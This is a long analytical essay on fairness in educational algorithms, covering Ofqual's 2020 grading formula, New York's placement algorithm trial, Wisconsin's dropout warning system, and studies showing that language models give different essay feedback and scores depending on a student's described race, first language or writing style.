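Ofqual treated small classes differently because no statistical model can reliably predict the grades of a handful of people. It measured class size with the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the total past entry, an average that stays closer to the smaller number. If the result was below 5, the teachers' grades stood. If it was above 15, the boards used only the statistical prediction, and in between they blended the two. A school with three Latin students this year and nine in the past three years has a harmonic mean of 4.5, so all three students would keep an A* from their teachers. With five students this year and 15 before, the figure is 7.5, and the teachers' grades made up three-quarters of the blend. For the biology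 class of 25, with 75 predecessors, the figure is 37.5, so the boards used only the statistical prediction.

Ofqual knew this rule would be generous. In a simulation on 2019 data, it assumed that teachers would put 30% of students one grade too high. The rule then raised the share of A*s by about 0.6 percentage points across all A levels, but by 7.8 points in Latin and 12.8 in Classical Greek. Ofqual considered lowering everyone's results to bring the national figures back down, but decided against it because students in large classes would have received lower grades to offset the generous grades in small ones. Students in large classes still had to compete for university places with students whose grades came from their teachers. Private schools tend to have smaller classes, so the rule probably favoured them.

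### The results and the protests

At least one person foresaw the problem. In an email released under freedom of information law and published by Schools Week (John Dickens, 2021), they warned that inequality would be "baked into the system" if students were judged on their schools' past results, and that the method would penalise improving schools.

The results came out on 13 August. *Beyond "Fairness"* (Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues, 2021) cites a Guardian report that almost 40% of English students had A-level results downgraded, and describes the algorithm as biased against students from schools in poorer areas. Ofqual emphasised that 96.4% of calculated grades were within one grade of the teacher's. Both figures can be right. In the invented biology class, 14 of the 25 students get a lower grade than their teachers gave them, yet all 25 are within one grade.

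Ofqual also reported that it had found no evidence of bias. Before the summer it had tested the method on 2019, when the real results were known, and checked whether the method's errors depended on a school's share of girls, poorer students, ethnic minorities and several other groups. Most of the effects across the eight subjects it checked were tiny. The strongest was in GCSE history, where the method overestimated the share of passes at grade 4 or above by 1.6 percentage points for a school with ten percentage points more poor white students, an error in the students' favour.

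This is good evidence that the method did not make large errors against whole groups of schools. It is much weaker evidence that the best student in the biology class got the right grade, because a school's average can be accurate even if hers is not. Ofqual also assumed, when calculating its accuracy figures, that teachers had ranked their students correctly.

Ofqual and its critics were partly judging the algorithm by different standards. Ofqual said its method was meant to neither narrow nor widen the existing gaps between groups. People who consider those gaps unjust won't be reassured by an algorithm that reproduces them accurately.

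Students chanted "F*ck the algorithm" at the large protests that followed. On 17 August, the authorities decided to award the teachers' grades instead, according to a notice on the official *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020). Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) confirms that each student received the teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher.

### What better statistics could have repaired

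Statisticians could have fixed some of this by mixing each school's past results with national ones, so that no school had a predicted A* share of zero. With a 30% weight on the national A* rate of 7.7%, the invented school's predicted share would be 2.3%, enough for one A*. But the top student in every class of 25 with that record would then get an A*, including those who would never have earned one in an exam. Adding a trend for improving schools would also have helped some students. But with 25 results a year, it is hard to tell whether a school has improved or just had a lucky year.

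No repair of this kind would have given the algorithm any evidence about a student's own work in biology beyond her place in the ranking. In a normal year, a student at a school with no A* in three years can still earn one by writing an excellent paper, but in 2020 she could do nothing to change her result. Ofqual argued that its predictions were about as accurate as exam marking is consistent. That may well be true, but a student whose examiner makes a mistake has at least been judged on her own work. The accuracy figures don't measure this difference, which makes it a good example of the formalism trap.

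The other main cause was the authorities' policy decision to keep national results close to those of earlier years. No formula could do that while also accepting the teachers' grades. The reversal also had drawbacks, because it let grades rise far more than Ofqual had wanted and left students with cautious teachers at a disadvantage. Both options were unfair in different ways, and a more accurate model would not have settled which to choose.

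### When an accurate model serves an unjust arrangement

Madaio and colleagues go further than Selbst and colleagues, arguing that a model can work equally well for every group and still do harm by helping an unjust arrangement run smoothly. They draw on Black feminist scholars, who describe racism, sexism and other forms of oppression as interlocking systems that ordinary institutions sustain through their routines, even if most of the people involved intend no harm. They also quote the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who writes that much of what seems routine and reasonable "reproduces unjust social arrangements, without ever burning a cross".

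Exam proctoring software illustrates this view. In other settings, face detection has worked less well for women and people of colour, and developers could in principle correct that. But the corrected software would still treat some behaviour as normal and the rest as suspicious. It would still flag a student whose disability makes her move unusually, or one with a child in the room. Better face detection wouldn't prevent these flags, because the software would be working as its makers intended.

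Madaio and colleagues make a similar argument about software that scans students' messages for signs of violence. Such software may misread African American English, since language models have rated social media posts written in it as more toxic than posts in mainstream English. But they also object that once the software flags a student, the school may send a disciplinary officer, and the student may end up with a record she wouldn't otherwise have had.

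In the 1960s, American researchers described minority children as "culturally deprived" and recommended treating them as potential dropouts. Madaio and colleagues think that the label "at risk" in dropout prediction can work in the same way and become a self-fulfilling prophecy once teachers see a student as likely to drop out. They also point out that the models learn from records of a school system that has treated Black students worse for decades. Even if a school could predict perfectly who will drop out, it would still need to work out how to keep those students enrolled.

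*Fairness Across Fields* (2026) makes the related argument that judging fairness only by how results are distributed hides the conditions that produced them. It uses university admissions as an example of how this simplification can reproduce inequality.

This structural account fits the 2020 grades well. Madaio and colleagues argue that a fairness test would not have fixed the algorithm, because its basic premise was to grade students by past results. Ofqual did test for group differences and found little evidence of them, but students still refused to accept the system.

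The structural account is less convincing about the harm that particular systems do. Whether an early warning flag hurts a student depends largely on what the adviser does next, and Madaio and colleagues support their claim about labels more with history than with measurements of current systems. Exam results also differ by income and ethnicity every year, so if reproducing those gaps is a reason to condemn the 2020 algorithm, it is also a reason to condemn the 2019 exams, which some readers won't want to do. Madaio and colleagues might accept this, since they criticise standardised testing too. But then the structural account can't explain why students protested against the algorithm and not against the exams. The sociotechnical account can, because it considers procedure as well as outcomes, and an exam gives each student a chance to show what she can do.

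### The objection that it blames everything

*A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) holds that every component of a system, including its environment, helps to create unfairness, and that the social and technical components are equally involved. One objection is that if the data, the developers, the teachers, the law and history all contribute to bias, it is hard to know what a head teacher should do about it. Such an account can also let everyone avoid responsibility. For example, the company can blame society and the school can blame the company, while a student's wrong grade goes uncorrected.

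Selbst and colleagues admit that nobody can design for every social circumstance. They advise drawing the boundary around at least one technical element and one social one, and being clear about which parts of the system a fairness claim covers. For example, a college could study its dropout scores together with its advisers' phone calls and leave out the labour market. This study would be manageable, and it would be enough to show that advisers were not reaching most of the commuters.

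Others have turned the five traps into checklists. In *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems*, part of a UNICEF toolkit, Nolan asks developers to check whether the variable they are predicting is a proxy for the outcome they want. For example, a college is using a proxy if it predicts which students will drop out when it wants to know who needs help.

The objection also confuses contributing to a problem with being able to fix it. Unequal schooling, generous teachers, the grading formula and the goal of stable national results all contributed to what happened in 2020. Nobody could have repaired unequal schooling before university terms began, but the authorities could replace the grading rule, and did so within four days of the results. For each part of a system, a school can ask who controls it and how much would change if they acted. In the commuter example, one adviser who works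 evenings would probably do more good than any adjustment to the model. The sociotechnical account can therefore guide people if its users are willing to say which parts matter most.

This objection is harder to answer on the structural account. Madaio and colleagues say they offer no solutions because neat ones would undermine their argument. That position is consistent, but it won't help a college choose between two models that predict dropout.

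Madaio and colleagues give some guidance on whether to build a system at all, and on who should decide. They recommend design justice, an approach from Sasha Costanza-Chock that examines who gets the benefits and burdens of a design and involves the affected communities in making it. They want those communities to be able to end a project if there is no way to make it fair. They are wary of consultations used only to approve what designers have already decided.

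Giving students and teachers more say has its own risks. A teacher might ask for software that adapts to each child's "learning style", which research suggests may be ineffective or even harmful. Holstein and Doroudi reply that designers can listen to other people's expertise without giving up their own, and that it is useful to know in advance how teachers are likely to use a product.

Madaio and colleagues cite the English protests as an example of people organising against an unjust system. But they point out that such protests come after a system has done harm, and they want people to have the power to stop it earlier.

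## Whether algorithms predict and place students more fairly than schools do

A school that refuses an algorithm still has to decide which students to help and which courses to put them in, and the test scores or staff judgement it uses instead can also be biased. Defenders of educational AI therefore argue that people should compare an algorithm with the practice it would replace, rather than with a perfectly fair one. If a college replaces a slightly biased algorithm with a very biased test, its students are worse off.

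### What the algorithm replaces

There are good reasons to distrust teachers' judgements. In 2020, some teachers in England estimated grades more generously than others. *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* (Gándara and Anahideh, 2025) lists teacher bias, segregation and unequal funding among the disadvantages that some groups have long faced. Research by Kleinberg and colleagues suggests that a machine-learning model could make bail decisions in American courts less biased than they are when judges decide alone.

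The evidence against placement tests is more direct. At least 71% of American colleges use a test to sort new students into college-level or remedial courses. Students pay tuition for remedial courses but earn no credit towards a degree, and 68% of early-stage students at two-year colleges had taken one in 2011–12. *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students* (Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez, 2024) examined how well the most widely used test predicts results. Among students who had gone straight into a college-level course, test scores typically accounted for less than 1% of the variation in who passed English and roughly 10% in maths. High school grades accounted for about another 10% in each subject. These figures exclude students whom the test had kept out of college-level courses, so the test may predict results somewhat better across all applicants.

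### The trial at seven colleges

Bergman and colleagues tested an alternative at seven community colleges in New York State between 2016 and 2018. For each college and subject, they fitted a simple regression to past students' records and used it to estimate a new student's chance of getting at least a C in the first college-level course. The inputs varied by college but typically included test scores, high school grades and the time since the student left school. The model did not use race or sex. It was about as complicated as the colleges' existing software could handle.

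Each college then set a cut-off, the lowest estimated chance of passing that would get a student into the college-level course. Bergman and colleagues gave staff spreadsheets showing the likely results of each cut-off. In a hypothetical example, the existing English test lets in 40% of students, of whom 60% pass. A cut-off of 45% on the algorithm would let in 75% of students with the same pass rate. Staff chose cut-offs that they expected to keep pass rates the same.

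The sample was 12,526 first-year students. After the placement test, the software randomly assigned each student to the usual test-score rule or to the algorithm, and neither the students nor their instructors knew which had been used. In the algorithm group, 23% of maths placements and 55% of English placements differed from what the test alone would have given. Two-thirds of the maths changes and nine-tenths of the English changes moved students to a higher-level course. The rest moved students down, so a few had to take a remedial course because of the algorithm.

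| Effect of the algorithm, in percentage points | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Placed in the college-level course | +6.6 | +32 |
| Took it in the first term | +2.6 | +14 |
| Passed it in the first term | +1.9 | +7 |

Not all the students placed in the course took it, probably because they didn't have to take it in their first term. Judging from the figures, only about half of the additional English students passed that term. Some students therefore failed or abandoned a course that the test would have kept them out of. Even so, the algorithm group earned 0.56 more college credits on average and attempted 1.1 fewer remedial ones. In the earliest cohort, the gain in credits was larger after two and a half years. Students saved about $150 each, while the colleges paid about $140 more per student to set up and run the system, much of it for typing in high school transcripts by hand.

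Bergman and colleagues found that placement in college-level courses rose for every group they compared except men in maths. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, the gain in English was significantly larger for Black students than for White students, and the gain in maths was larger for women than for men. Hispanic students also gained in maths, but less than White students. Pass rates stayed similar across groups.

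A group can get fewer places because fewer of its members are ready for the course or because the rule underrates them. To tell which, researchers need to know how rejected students would have done, which colleges can't normally observe. One college in the trial came close, because at least one of the two rules would have let in 99% of its students to college-level English and 93% to maths. Students were randomly assigned to a rule, so the researchers could see how a random sample of nearly all of them did in the course.

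The table shows how many percentage points less likely the first group was to get a college-level place than students in the second group who would do equally well in the course. A minus sign means the first group was more likely to get a place, and an asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant. The figures for the maths test are the lower of two estimates.

| | Maths test | Maths algorithm | English test | English algorithm |
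|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and White students | 15 | 6.0 to 6.8 | 21 | 0.5* |
| Hispanic and White students | 14 | 1.4 to 2.4* | 13 | 0 |
| Women and men | 13 | 1.9 to 2.0* | −2.7* | −0.5* |

The algorithm was still biased against Black students in maths, but less than half as much as the test. In English, the test's large racial gaps almost disappeared under the algorithm.

Some of the benefit may not have needed an algorithm. Bergman and colleagues estimated that only 10% of students in maths and 6% in English would earn more credits by starting in a remedial course. If that is right, a college could have helped many students just by lowering the cut-off on its old test. Better predictions still mattered for deciding which students to place in college-level courses. Pass rates for students favoured only by the algorithm were 10 percentage points higher in maths and 12 points higher in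 English than for students favoured only by the test.

The trial also found a weakness that ordinary testing would have missed. A college's old records contain college-level English results only for students whom the test let in, so a model's predictions for everyone else are extrapolations. At the college with nearly complete results, a model trained only on students the test favoured had an average squared error of 0.39 in English, compared with 0.23 for a model without that restriction. In maths the errors were almost the same.

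The trial compared an algorithm with a test, so it doesn't show whether the algorithm would do better than an adviser who had read a student's transcript and talked to her for half an hour.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin introduced its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. The software used more than 40 facts about each student, including attendance, suspensions, test scores, race and family income, to estimate the student's chance of graduating from high school on time. Schools received lists with a green, yellow or red mark beside each student's name for low, moderate or high risk.

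*Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, published by the news site The Markup in 2023, reports that the state's algorithm was wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate on time. It was wrong significantly more often for Black and Hispanic students than for White students, and the state had known since 2021 that the predictions were unfair.

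According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, students got a red mark if their estimated chance of graduating on time was below 78.5%, even after the software added a margin of error. A red mark therefore did not mean that a student would probably drop out. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, studied about 215,000 students and found that nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and just under 70% of the high-risk (red) group. In a year group of 1,000, about 110 students would get a red mark, and roughly 75 of those would graduate on time. The software ranked students reasonably well, but a teacher who took a red mark to mean that a student would not graduate on time would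 usually be mistaken.

Perdomo and colleagues also found a racial bias that seems to run the other way. Among students with an 80% chance of graduating on time, White students scored around 0.35 and non-White students closer to 0.6. A lower score means higher risk, so a school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would reach White students before equally at-risk non-White students. The same pattern held for students with and without disabilities, and for richer and poorer students.

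Both findings can be true if The Markup's comparison counts the share of future graduates who got a red mark. Suppose 400 of 1,000 Black students get a red mark and 260 of them graduate, while 30 of 1,000 White students get one and 24 of them graduate. The marks are wrong less often for Black students (65% against 80%), yet far more Black graduates received one. This is another conflict between fairness criteria. Which problem is worse depends on what happens to students who get a red mark. Non-White students unfairly miss out on help if marked students are given a tutor, but if marked students are treated with suspicion, the false alarms fall mostly on Black students.

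### Whether the warnings helped

Perdomo and colleagues used the cut-off to estimate how the red mark affected graduation. For most students the margin of error was about 3 points, so a score of 75.4 got a red mark and 75.6 a yellow one. Students with scores that close are otherwise much alike, so a difference in their graduation rates probably comes from the mark. Using 1,888 students near the line, in districts that had looked at the scores, they estimated that a red mark raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 11.6.

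The Markup, which saw the study before publication, reported that the system had no effect on graduation for high-risk students. The published result, which came after nearly a decade of predictions, is less definite. It rules out neither zero effect nor a gain of 5 points, which would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th.

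One reason for the uncertainty is that nobody knows what the schools did with the scores. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state never prescribed how schools should act on a score and collected no systematic data on the help students received. The state did recommend that schools attend to high-risk students first, and offered some training. But Sara Croney, a district superintendent, told The Markup, "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'"

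Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything known about each student and a second only on facts about the school and district, such as class test averages and local incomes. From a test set of about 40,000 students, each model picked the 11% it scored lowest. In the first model's group, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the second's. The first model was better at finding future dropouts, but Perdomo and colleagues argue that the difference hardly matters for allocating help. If tutoring adds 5 percentage points to each student's chance of graduating, it produces the same number of extra graduates in either group.

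That argument assumes that tutoring works equally well in both groups, which nobody has tested. Targeting whole schools also misses struggling students at good ones. About 10% of the test students were outside the school-based high-risk group even though the individual model put their chance of graduating below 90%. Perdomo and colleagues reply that these students' schools have fewer students at risk and more staff time for each. They also warn against applying their result to places like New York City, because the result depends on how segregated Wisconsin is. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts.

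A list of schools does have one clear advantage, which is that it's easier to act on. Perdomo told The Markup that school-level data offer "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". A state can give a struggling school smaller classes or better buildings, but it can't give them to one student with a red mark.

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023 and has not restored them. On-time graduation later reached 92%, the highest rate since the current measure began in 2009–10, according to the department's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*. This rate is weak evidence of the effect of switching the system off, because most of the students who graduated in 2025 were in eighth grade in 2020–21, when schools still had the scores.

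### What a risk label does to a student

Like Madaio and colleagues, Dutta (2026) warns in *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* that an "at risk" label can cause the failure it predicts. Dutta adds that accuracy figures can't reveal this harm, because the student's failure makes the score look right. *Lost in Translation* (2022), an interview study of machine learning in education, argues that showing risk scores directly to students, teachers or administrators can worsen students' results.

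Former Wisconsin students disliked the labels when reporters told them about the system. Kennise Perry, who thought her schools had probably considered her high risk, told The Markup that the state was "not even giving them a chance". In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Mia Townsend suggested using the predictions to improve conditions in places like the north side of Milwaukee, where Townsend had gone to school. Perdomo and colleagues propose something similar.

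The comparison of students near the cut-off gives some evidence on whether labels harm students. If red marks mainly lowered teachers' expectations, students just below the line should have graduated less often than those just above it. The estimate is that they graduated more often, and even the bottom of the interval is a fall of only 2 points. But the estimate is an average across schools, some of which may have helped students while others stigmatised them. It also covers only graduation. The students The Markup interviewed hadn't known the system existed, and students who can see their own label might react differently.

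How schools use the label matters more than its wording. Middle schools in Racine once used the scores to choose students for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom. A student who was wrongly flagged could miss lessons.

### Unequal errors in predicting who finishes college

Gándara and Anahideh also found that fairness depends on how predictions are used. They trained several models on nationally representative American data on students followed from 2002, to predict which students at four-year colleges would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of finishing high school. Among students who did graduate, the models wrongly predicted failure for 21% of Hispanic and 20% of Black students, compared with 12% of White and 6% of Asian students. Among students who did not graduate, the models overestimated White and Asian students'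 chances of success, putting them at 61% and 68%, compared with 39% and 32% for Black and Hispanic students.

In admissions, these errors would exclude Black and Hispanic students who would have graduated. If a college used the same predictions to offer support, it would give some help to Black and Hispanic students who didn't need it and miss White and Asian students who did.

Gándara and Anahideh tried four ways of reducing the bias. Two changed the data before training, for example by giving some students more weight, and two built a fairness requirement into the training itself. Changing the training generally worked better. It cut the rate at which Hispanic students were wrongly predicted to fail from 21% to about 2%, a much larger improvement than Dang and colleagues got on maths exercises. But a model can reduce this error by predicting success for more people, which may mean missing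 more of those who will fail. No method removed the disparities for every group and every definition of fairness.

These were research models, and no college acted on their predictions. They can show how their errors would differ between groups but not whether an adviser would have done better.

### Why a similar prediction helps in one place and not in another

In New York, a student who scored above the cut-off could take the college-level course that term, and no one had to find time to help her. In Wisconsin, the score was posted on a website that about a third of districts did not open in a typical year. Schools that did open it still needed a counsellor, a tutor and some idea of what would work.

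Randomised trials of early warning systems support this explanation. In one trial, the US Department of Education assigned about half of 73 Midwestern schools to adopt a system. After a year, Perdomo and colleagues report, those schools had slightly less chronic absence but no improvement in suspensions or low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the system also reduced course failure in this trial. The schools had serious trouble putting the system into practice. A second trial, in 41 schools over two years, had similar results.

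Georgia State University's predictive system checks more than 40,000 undergraduates daily against about 800 risk factors, and the university hired enough advisers to contact students within about 48 hours of an alert. It also gave small grants to students who were on course to graduate but owed a modest balance. The university reports that graduation rates rose and that gaps by race and income narrowed sharply. Dutta thinks the advisers and grants caused much of the improvement and calls the model the smallest part of the system. That seems likely, but without a comparison group nobody can separate their effects from the model's.

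Purdue University's claim about its warning system, Course Signals, is a reason to be careful with such reports. Purdue said that more students stayed enrolled after taking courses that used the system. Critics pointed out that students who leave after one term have little chance to take several of these courses, so the students who took the most were bound to be those who stayed longest.

The results also depended on what schools were already doing. The New York algorithm replaced a test that was poor at predicting who would pass, so adding high school grades improved the predictions a lot. Wisconsin could have used a list of struggling schools to find students nearly as much in need as those the software found. Most of the New York students whose placement changed moved into a harder course, which is a sign of higher expectations, while a red mark in Wisconsin could lead to a tutor or to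 the separate classroom in Racine.

### What each view of bias can claim

Those who see bias as a measurable fault can point to the New York trial, where researchers measured the unfairness of two rules and replaced the worse one. They can also point to Wisconsin, where equally at-risk students received unequal scores, a gap that Perdomo and colleagues think known statistical methods could reduce. Correcting the scores would have ranked students more fairly, but schools would still have had no set plan for helping those ranked most at risk.

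The sociotechnical account deals better with that problem because it covers the cut-offs, advisers and courses as well as the model. It also fits the New York results, since college staff chose how many students to let in and could have used the same algorithm to let in fewer.

Wisconsin's history is the best evidence for the view that bias comes from an unequal society. In 2011 the education department asked for $20 million to send directly to struggling districts. The governor, Scott Walker, removed that money from the budget and cut state funding for schools by nearly $800 million. The department began piloting the software the next year. When The Markup asked whether the system was racist, a department spokesperson replied, "It's math that reflects our systems." Madaio and colleagues would agree, and they object to the software for that reason.

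The New York trial is harder to reconcile with this view, because the algorithm was trained on the records of students from unequal schools and still treated equally capable Black and Hispanic students more fairly than the test did. A critic could answer that almost anything would have been fairer than that test, and that comparing two ways of filling remedial courses leaves out whether students need the courses. Bergman and colleagues themselves estimate that about nine in ten students would do at least as well without them.

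## Whether AI treats student writing differently by who wrote it

The models in New York and Wisconsin used records such as grades and attendance. Other software analyzes students' essays to comment on them, mark them or estimate whether AI wrote them. A student's sentences often show what language she speaks at home and how much formal writing she has read. If this software treats two groups differently, the cause may be its training data, a choice by its designers or the way teachers use it. The cause matters because a school can change how its teachers use a tool but usually can't retrain the model.

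### Feedback on identical essays

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) kept each essay the same and changed the description of its writer. They gave 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders to four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Meta's Llama), which commented on each one in the role of a middle school English teacher. Half the essays were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-shaped hill on Mars is a natural landform. The researchers then had the models comment on each essay again with one sentence added to the prompt, such as "The student is Black / African American."

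The models commented differently on the same essays depending on how the prompt described the writer. When it said that the writer was an English learner, the models wrote more about spelling, verb tenses and capital letters, and less about evidence and counterarguments. Students described as Hispanic also got many corrections to their English, although nothing in the prompt said they were still learning it. Students described as Black got more praise for their personal experience, and more suggestions to connect it to history and society. Students described as girls got warmer comments, such as "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!" Feedback for students described as White focused on claims, evidence and clarity.

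A few striking comments could be due to chance, so Tan and colleagues also counted words. For each word, they compared its odds of appearing in feedback for one description of a student with its odds in feedback for another. Suppose "powerful" appears 60 times in 100,000 words of feedback for students described as Black and 20 times in 100,000 words for students described as White. The odds ratio is about 3, and its natural logarithm is about 1.1. A word that appears three times in one set and once in the other has the same ratio, but that difference could easily be due to chance. To account for this, they divided each log-odds ratio by its standard error to get a z-score, which is about 4.3 for the common word and 0.95 for the rare one. They also adjusted the counts using each word's frequency in both sets combined, which makes the estimates for rare words more stable. They kept words that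 appeared at least 30 times and had a z-score beyond 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

From these, Tan and colleagues made a list of the 20 most distinctive words for each description, leaving out words about the essay topics. The list for English learners includes "spelling", "tense" and "mistake", and the list for Black students includes "powerful", "experience" and "systemic". They then measured concentration, the percentage of words in a piece of feedback that come from a given list. This calculation ignores topic words and very common words such as "the".

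| Description added to the prompt | Concentration with no description | Concentration with the description | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| English learner | 4.9% | 8.7% | 78% |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | 6.6% | 102% |
| Black | 1.0% | 2.9% | 180% |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 3.7% | 118% |
| Asian | 2.4% | 3.9% | 59% |
| Female | 6.1% | 6.7% | 9% |

The 180% increase for Black students is the largest in proportion, but it starts from a very small base. In 200 words of feedback, it means about six words from the list instead of two. For English learners, the number rises from about 10 to 17, which a student is more likely to notice. The models also used slightly more of the words on the Black students' list when the prompt said the student was White, so mentioning race at all had some effect.

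These percentages probably overstate the effect somewhat. The researchers chose words that were unusually common in that feedback and then counted them in the same feedback, so they were bound to find some increase. A stricter test would choose the words using half of the essays and count them in the other half. The word lists for race and gender also depended on the assignment. For those lists, only 24% to 38% of the top words were the same for the community service letters and the Mars essays, compared with 63% to 72% for descriptions of learning needs or motivation, although many of the words that differed were near-synonyms. The finding about English learners is therefore more secure than the exact list of words for any racial group.

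Teachers may not type a student's race into a prompt, so Tan and colleagues also tested names alone, such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily. Black-associated names produced more of the words on the Black students' list, but the effects of names were smaller and less consistent than those of stating race, and often too noisy to interpret.

All four models also date from 2024 or earlier, and their makers have since released several newer generations. Tan and colleagues did not test a current model, but they expect the problem to continue, citing research in which similar biases persisted across generations of models.

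### Whether extra praise is a favour

del Guidice (2026), in *Study finds more AI praise for Black students, softer treatment of females*, reported the results for Fox News under a headline that could suggest the models were favouring some students. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, emphasised the criticism that those students had missed. Both descriptions fit the data. They differ on what feedback is for. If it is a reward, the student who gets more praise has done better. If it is meant to help her revise, she has done worse than a classmate who learned that his second paragraph had no evidence.

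The word lists mostly support the second reading. Feedback for students described as Black used "evidence", "claim", "specific" and "unclear" less often, which are words used in advice a writer can act on. It also used "spelling" and "grammar" less often, so these students heard less about both large and small faults. Favouritism doesn't explain the feedback for English learners, which Tan and Phalen told Fox News was "intensely negative and corrective". But nobody in this study revised an essay, so it can't show whether the students who got more praise would have learned less. The praise might have encouraged some of them to write more.

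Teachers do something similar. Tan and colleagues cite research finding that teachers, especially White teachers, gave minority students too much praise and avoided substantive criticism for fear of appearing racist. Other studies they cite found that teachers expected less of English learners and students with learning disabilities. So a school that dropped the software might not get fairer feedback. To find out, researchers would have to give teachers the same 600 essays with the same descriptions, which Tan and colleagues did not do.

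Tan told The Hechinger Report that the models had learned these patterns from human writing. Tan and Phalen told Fox News that companies' efforts to remove negative stereotypes may have introduced some of the positive ones. They said they could only speculate, because the companies keep their training methods secret.

The largest effects appeared only when someone put a description of the student in the prompt. A teacher might do that to get better-tailored comments. A feedback tool's designers might also do it without the teacher knowing, by connecting the tool to the school's database, which may record language status, disability and past grades. Most companies don't publish their prompts, so a teacher may have no way to check. Tan recommends that teachers read the comments before passing them on. That would catch an insulting comment, but it takes time, and a teacher who reads one polite,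 encouraging comment can't see that another student would have got a more useful one.

### Scores and writing style

In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote correct answers to 60 questions, 20 each in maths, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer three ways: with grammar mistakes, in informal language, and with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. They had two open models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, mark all the versions out of 10. In the prompt, they told the models to judge only the content and not to take off points for grammar, style or informal language.

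Both models took points off the essays anyway. Informal versions lost an average of 1.9 points with Llama and 1.2 with Qwen. Non-native phrasing lowered scores by 1.35 and 0.9 points, and grammar mistakes lowered them by 0.6 and 0.3. In maths and programming, most differences were close to zero, and only one of the 12 comparisons was statistically significant, a loss of 0.4 points for non-native phrasing in maths with Qwen.

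Jadhav and colleagues suggest that the models learned to associate informal language with poor quality because informal writing in their training data comes largely from places like social media. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it. A simpler explanation for the contrast between subjects may be that an essay is harder to rewrite in slang without weakening its argument, while it is easy to check that a rewritten maths solution still reaches the same answer. The researchers intended the content to stay the same, but they did not report human marks for the rewritten versions, which might also have been lower.

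The result is still a warning for teachers who rely on instructions in the prompt. A history teacher who tells the software to ignore grammar may wrongly believe she has fixed the problem, and she would have to mark some of the essays herself to find out.

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared five open models with human raters and found that the models often scored grammar and conventions lower. It did not compare groups of students, but one set of essays was written entirely by English learners, and on that set even the model closest to the human raters gave scores about 0.7 points lower on a five-point scale. Kucia and colleagues propose estimating this gap from a small sample of human-marked essays and adding it to every score. That would correct the average, but if the models are harshest on students who make the most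 grammar mistakes, those students' scores would still be too low.

Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reports research in which AI tools typically gave higher marks than people did. A tool that raises marks across a whole class can still raise some students' marks less than others'.

### Scores and first language

In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) tested a version of Google's Gemma 3 on 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. The essays included 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 first languages, and trained human raters had placed each one in a low, medium or high band. The model, which had learned to score from 480 other essays, chose the same band as the raters for 78% of the essays and was off by two bands on only two essays.

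The model's mistakes differed by the writer's language. Of the essays the raters had put in the high band, the model placed 48% of those by Japanese speakers in the medium band, compared with 14% of those by German speakers. Of the essays in the low band, it placed 52% of those by speakers of four European languages in a higher band, compared with 34% of those by Chinese, Japanese and Korean speakers. Within each band, the European group's scores were 0.2 to 0.3 points higher on the five-point scale.

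Gayed found that the mix of writers' languages in the 480 training essays did not explain this. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote nearly the same number of those essays (56 and 52), yet the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it.

Gayed leaves two explanations open. The model may be reacting to features of writing that come from the writer's first language and have little to do with quality. The score bands may also be too broad. The high band covers scores from 4 to 5, so if German speakers in it mostly earned a 5 and Japanese speakers mostly earned a 4, a fair model would also score the German speakers higher. Gayed could not check this because the public data contain only the bands.

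The figures give some support to the second explanation. The raters put 61% of German speakers' essays in the high band, compared with 17% of Japanese speakers' essays, and a group with so many high essays probably has more of them near the top of that band. If broad bands are the cause, the languages with the most high ratings should also be the ones the model scored most generously within each band. German, Hindi, French and Spanish are the top four on both measures, and across all 11 languages the correlation is about 0.94. Hindi's position is also hard to explain as a difference between Europe and East Asia. The model could still be biased, since it and the raters could share a prejudice, but the gap is weaker evidence of bias than it first appears. The testing organisation, ETS, could settle much of the question by comparing the model's scores with the raters' original ones.

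Other studies have found little or no gender bias. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Yancey and colleagues in which GPT-4's scoring bias did not vary significantly by gender or first language. When Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on American school essays, they found almost no gender bias but did find differences by first language.

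It is hard to say whether human markers would be fairer on the same work. Research cited by Tan and colleagues suggests teachers' gender stereotypes can affect how they judge students' work. But the studies by Gayed and by Yang and colleagues treat human scores as correct, so, as with the school violence records, they can't detect a bias that the model and the human raters share. The gaps they report show only how the model's marking differs from human marking, and the total unfairness could be larger or smaller.

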